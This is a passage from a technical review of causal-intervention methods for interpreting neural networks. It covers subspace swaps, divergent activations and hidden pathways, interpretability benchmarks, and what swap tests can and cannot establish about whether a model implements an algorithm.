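Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that Makelov and colleagues have discovered facts about distributed representations, and that the proposed criterion would also rule out good explanations. They apply the criterion to h₃, which both sides accept as carrying the input. Only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects the output. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping from input 5 into input 1 with the effective part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the output moves only 20% of the intended amount.

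That figure depends on leaving the effective part at its reduced length. Swaps along a direction normally use a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the part to that length. They expect rescaling to make the loss of effect worse, but in this example it removes the loss: the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because its effective part points along (0, 2, 1) too. The rescaled test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones when there is a single output, though it can in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

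Wu and colleagues argue more convincingly that the small network has two correct descriptions. If the combination of h₁ and h₂ becomes one of the axes, it carries the input to the output, and h₃ loses its special role. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction in their toy network is artificial, but reply that changing the axes this way in GPT-2 would mean mixing the activations of different components, which seem to have different functions. They also admit that the block might contain two signals that ordinarily cancel out, but consider this unlikely because random weights give the same result.

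The two groups also interpret the experiment differently. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find the variable, so they see no successful explanation that could have misled anyone. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share such a task, so one that removes nearly half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only mean "return the source's answer".

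Much of this dispute is about what a successful swap shows. The swap in the toy network shows that a researcher can control the output through the learned direction. However, the result for GPT-2's whole feed-forward block counts against the claim that the block passes on the order of the names in ordinary runs.

### Activations that no input produces

Dormant units are one example of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that swapping coordinates almost always produces unnatural activations eventually. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie in the disc, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside it. Swaps are certain to stay within the region of natural activations only if that region is a box aligned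 with the axes. The paper also measures this divergence in language models for learned rotations, for sparse autoencoders, and for adding the average difference between two classes.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, as with any change to h₁ above. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In the study's example, a network outputs "A" if any of three ReLU units is positive. Natural inputs from class A activate one of the first two units, and those from class B activate none. The third unit, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), is 0 for all natural inputs.

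The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class-B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A" as intended. But the first two units are still 0, and the third alone produces the answer. An extended example adds a third possible answer, "C", and a separate context value. The same intervention then produces "A" in some contexts and "C" in others, so a test that used only contexts where it produces "A" would miss the side effect.

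The proposed remedy keeps swapped activations close to natural ones:

loss = ordinary swap loss + ε × distance between swapped and target activations

The target is the average of natural activations for which the high-level variables have the values the swap should produce. On the price task from the Alpaca experiments, a small ε reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy.

A modified version uses only the distance, measured separately for each variable's coordinates. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, measured by how far the swapped activations would have to move to match the natural distribution. Interchange accuracy was 99.7% with the ordinary loss and 99.88% with the new one, so accuracy alone would barely have shown the drop in divergence. Rotations fitted with the new loss were also more accurate on classes left out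 of the fitting. Across the fitted rotations, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

The study acknowledges that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well distance indicates that one is. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure they were inactive on every test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

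On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activations identified these false successes less accurately than guessing in every model. The false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Distributed alignment search also readily used the planted pathways. When it could use pathways that pushed individual units out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task got most of their effect from those pathways.

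Liu and Chen propose checking later layers instead. Their test holds each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when a pathway pushed single units out of range, but was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

The test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful interventions on subject-verb agreement when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the variable. Hidden pathways of the kind the test can detect therefore seem rare in ordinary searches on these tasks.

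A successful test deserves more suspicion when the intervention is large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that steered two language models towards a different answer. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in activations, and steering at the natural scale had little effect.

Researchers can at least compare an intervention with a control of similar size. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), swapping activations at one token position in Gemma 3 restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while swapping them at the next position restored none. Activations at both positions were almost equally close to normal, so general disruption cannot explain the difference, although a hidden pathway still could.

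Tests with a learned map are the most vulnerable to unnatural states, because the search can select any coordinate that produces the right output. Using fixed units removes that search, but swapping them can still create combinations that no input produces. Interchange training trains the network to give the right output on swapped states, but doesn't require it to compute that output in the same way as on ordinary inputs, so training could in principle build a separate pathway for swapped states.

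If a causal model is learned only from ordinary runs, artificial states arise only when someone intervenes on the network to test the model. Saulus and colleagues' divisibility data included runs with overwritten neurons, so their learned model may partly describe how the networks respond to states they never reach on their own.

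## What each approach can verify

Researchers often sum up a successful experiment by saying that a network "implements" an algorithm. This can mean at least four different things. Take the result that Alpaca checks whether an amount is above the lower of two prices:

- The algorithm predicts Alpaca's answers under the swaps that the researchers ran.
- It predicts them under every possible swap between prompts of that kind.
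- It predicts Alpaca's behaviour on new kinds of prompt, for instance with prices in another currency.
- Alpaca really has a variable for "above the lower price" and uses it to work out the answer.

The table shows what each approach can establish about these claims.

| Claim | Testing | Training | Learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the tested swaps | Yes | Yes | Only once someone runs swaps | One can compare each prediction with the network's output |
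| Predicts all swaps | A bound on the failure rate, or certainty if there are few enough swaps to run them all | The same, or a proof if the loss on every pair is low enough | A theorem, if the assumptions about the system hold | A sample can miss rare failures |
| Predicts behaviour on new kinds of input | Only with tests on such inputs | Only with such tests, but the causal model can supply extra training examples | Only if the learned mechanisms still apply | Two networks can agree on every tested input and differ elsewhere |
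| Has the system's own variables | Only relative to the rival algorithms and maps considered | For the retrained network, at the assigned units | Up to relabelling and rescaling, if assumptions such as anchors hold | Several causal models can pass the same swaps |

Learning a causal model from low-level data can produce a theorem about all interventions before anyone has tried one. Saulus and colleagues have such a theorem but have not yet tested their learned factors with swaps.

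### How much a sample of swaps can show

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 random swaps and the network matches the algorithm every time. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so the researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. A handy approximation for other sample sizes is 3 divided by the number of swaps. Five failures in 1,000 would raise the upper limit to about 1%.

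Even a low failure rate can leave many failed swaps. A rate of 0.3% would mean 750 million failures among the 250 billion ordered pairs in one of the training experiments. To bring the upper limit on failures below one, the researcher would have to sample more pairs than exist. The zero-loss guarantee avoids this problem only because it covers every pair. Asiaee's guarantee, which turns small errors and wide margins into a minimum accuracy, covers only the swaps included in the average.

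The 0.3% limit also applies only to the distribution that supplied the pairs. Suppose 1% of the swaps involve additions in which a carry runs through several columns, such as 2,998 + 1,004. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 of them, and 10 successes would only show that the failure rate on these additions is below 26%.

The calculation also requires swaps that weren't used to fit a rotation or choose a layer. For example, in a test of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks beliefs, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases when the swaps were made at late layers. If the layer was chosen beforehand, 80 successes put an upper limit of 3.7% on the failure rate. If it was chosen as the best of the model's 80 layers, a standard correction for multiple tests raises that limit to 8.8%. Both figures apply only to simple stories that the model already answered correctly.

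### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same swaps. One of its two tracks measures how well a method locates a variable the researcher has already proposed. It covers five types of task and four language models, from GPT-2 small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. It includes only inputs the model answers correctly, and part of the test data is private.

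The pairs of inputs can separate variables that usually go together. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might first find the position of the right option and then look up its letter. If the base question has options A to D, and the right answer to the source question is the second option, labeled K, then swapping in the source's position should give "B", while swapping in its letter should give "K". For addition, the proposed variable is the carry. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping in the source's carry should change the answer from 42 to 32.

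The table gives the percentage of successful swaps at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The later score for the science questions comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026). The other later scores come from one team's non-linear methods in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe.

| Variable | Swapping all activations | Distributed alignment search | Later method |
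|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answer position, simple questions | 68 | 91 | 94 |
| Answer position, science questions | 72 | 84 | 92 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 83 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 64 | 79 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 45 | 65 | 65 |

We can learn little about the methods from the perfect scores for the answer letter, because copying everything also works. The scores for cities are hard to interpret because they combine two kinds of swap. In half of the swaps, the prompt asks about another attribute, so the answer should not change. The 64% for country could therefore mean that all of those swaps succeeded but only 28% of the swaps that should change the answer did. *PLOT* avoids this ambiguity by scoring the two kinds separately.

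The carry remains the clearest failure. Its 65% score is better than the 26% that a random set of directions achieved in Muratore and Mathis's experiments, but it is poor evidence that the models use the algorithm taught in school. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly. The competition team tried the simpler of its two non-linear methods on the carry and got no improvement, which is slight evidence against non-linear storage. Arad and colleagues add that even the gains on the other tasks need further checks, because non-linear maps are so flexible.

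Newer methods require less from the researcher. In Muratore and Mathis's method, the researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, but doesn't write an algorithm. The target for each swap comes from the model's probabilities. With the same data and amount of training, the method did about as well as distributed alignment search on the multiple-choice task, but worse on attributes of cities. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns features without supervision and then uses the benchmark's swaps to select the relevant ones. Its features did better than distributed alignment search on continents, and in Llama they came within two points of it on the other variables tested.

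Using the model's own answers also helps separate claims about the model from claims about the task. Muratore and Mathis tested 111 swaps on science questions where Gemma-2-2B had answered the source question wrongly. A faithful swap should transfer that wrong answer. Swaps did so in 85.9% of cases when training used the model's probabilities, and in 72.1% when it used the correct answers.

### Predicting correctness on unfamiliar inputs

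If an algorithm describes how a model gets its right answers, then checking whether the model is still following it should help to predict mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used distributed alignment search to locate a variable on familiar prompts. For each new prompt, they then did the following:

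1. Run the model on the new prompt and store the coordinates that should hold the variable.
2. Insert them into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the answers change as the algorithm predicts. A high count suggests that the answer to the new prompt is right.

For instance, the algorithm for the task with John and Mary records whether the repeated name came first or second. If the new prompt contains Chinese names, the value this variable takes on that prompt should still select the right name in an English sentence.

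Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to predict whether the answer is correct. They tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for one unfamiliar variation of each task, using the best of four confidence measures.

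| Task | Change to the prompt | Swapped variable | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two bounds? | New currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Who received the object? | Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Which country is the city in? | All example cities from one country | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
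| Concealing knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

The swapped variable gave the best predictions in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average score was about 14% higher than earlier methods' scores. It had no general advantage on familiar prompts. On ordinary exam questions it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence, and on ordinary price questions the probe did better. Many features correlate with right answers on familiar prompts, but few still do when the prompts change.

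The approach also worked when the researchers knew only part of the algorithm. For exam questions on subjects from law to algebra, they used only the variable for the answer's position, which may be why the approach's advantage over confidence was small on those questions.

The method detects some, but not all, of the cases where an algorithm found on familiar prompts stops holding on new ones. These results don't show that the algorithm will hold on new prompts. A score of 0.856 means that the method ranks about one in seven pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. Swap accuracy is also an imperfect guide to which variables will be useful for predicting mistakes. Predictions generally improved as swap accuracy rose, but some variables in early layers had high swap accuracy and predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily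 whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Muratore and Mathis found a variable that transfers only one way. They fitted directions for the answer's position using questions whose options were labeled with capital letters, then changed the labels without refitting. With lowercase letters, every swap succeeded. Swapping from a question with digits into one with the original letters worked in 92% to 96% of cases. Swapping into a question with digits worked in only 45% to 49%, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The model still records the position in the same place when the labels are digits, but evidently doesn't rely on that record alone, which tests using only letters would have given no reason to expect.

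### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the kind of causal evidence they need. They use the three levels of causal questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** do certain activations go along with refusal? A probe can answer this.
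- **Intervention:** does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? A swap can answer this for the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the activations are the only mechanism, or that they will matter for new attacks.
- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt that got past the model's defences, what change would have made the model refuse?

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Typically, researchers report a successful swap and then write that a component "encodes" a concept, or that they have found "the" circuit. The study assigned levels to verbs such as "encodes", whose meaning varies between fields, so it measures loose wording more than false conclusions.

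Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because an experimenter can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with one change and observe the result, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments under identical conditions. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. If a later component compensates for the change, the answer may stay the same even though it would have changed with that component frozen. Researchers have to specify which of these experiments the high-level model describes.

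Moving to a higher-level model doesn't show whether its variables are the system's own. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate question of identifiability, and how precisely one must identify the variables depends on the purpose. They suggest that a classifier needs the variables only up to a linear mixture, and that steering needs only the group of coordinates for a concept. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. A learned model that mixes two factors could therefore be good enough for some uses.

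### How large the systems have been

Testing has been applied to much larger networks than the other approaches have. Researchers have copied whole activations in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to test how it tracks beliefs. Searches for a learned rotation have used smaller models because they need gradients and many more runs. Huang and colleagues applied their method to a model with 13 billion parameters but not to one with 70 billion, citing the computation required.

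The networks that researchers have trained to follow a causal model are far smaller. They include ResNet18, with about 11 million parameters, and BERT, whose base version has about 110 million. Most of the InterpBench networks are even smaller.

The scale at which learning works is harder to summarize with one number. Sparse autoencoders and the method for finding differentiating concepts have worked on activations from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but they return variables without the mechanisms that connect them. Saulus and colleagues learned both the variables and the mechanisms from 96 neurons. The related method for gene data handled 1,000 variables, but these did not come from a trained network.

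Parameter counts can exaggerate the difference in scale between the approaches. The algorithm tested in the 405-billion-parameter model has only a few variables and covers very short stories, and a researcher can test it while ignoring everything else the network does. Training a network to follow a chosen causal model takes more compute as the whole network grows. Learning a causal model from neurons gets harder as the number of measured variables grows, even if only three or four factors matter.

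### Checks that all three approaches could use

A swap test works the same way whether the high-level model and map were proposed or learned, so a learned model could be tested like a proposed one. The researcher would fix the model, write down its predictions, and run swaps that played no part in fitting or selecting it. Following *PLOT*, the researcher would score swaps that should change a variable separately from swaps that shouldn't. A third set of swaps could use a new format, such as digits instead of letters. These tests would give Saulus and colleagues' method a score that could be compared with those of the other approaches.

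Another check compares a swap of the proposed variable with a swap of all the activations at the same place. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show that swapping along a learned direction often changes the output more than the full swap does. Suppose the base and source differ by 1 in each of two coordinates. The first coordinate raises the score of the source's answer by 3 and the second lowers it by 2. The full swap raises the score by 1, while swapping only the first coordinate raises it by 3. A search that rewards larger effects will therefore choose the first coordinate and leave out the second.

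When Qwen2.5-0.5B read short film reviews, a direction learned with the usual training objective moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, rather than to make the source's answer as likely as possible. Checking accuracy alone can miss the excess. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where a direction in the last state before the output had too large an effect, both the direction and replacing the entire input gave the right answer for every test pair.

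Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio between the effect of a full swap and the effect of a swap along a learned direction. If only the swap along the learned direction has an effect at some place, the direction is not evidence that the network uses that place. A full swap can also have no effect because another part of the network holds a second copy of the information, so they repeat the full swap while also swapping one other region of the same layer. The comparison is most useful after a search for a direction. There is less room for this kind of selection when a researcher assigned the units before training, but the comparison would still show how much of a layer's effect passes through those units.

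A ratio close to 1 doesn't prove that the direction is right. In the toy network with a dormant unit, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as swapping everything. Researchers could check more directly by running a learning method on a network with a known algorithm, such as one from InterpBench. They would withhold the algorithm from the method and see whether it recovers the variables that training put there. Most of the algorithms have several steps, so the result would also show whether the method finds the intermediate variables or only those close to the input and output.
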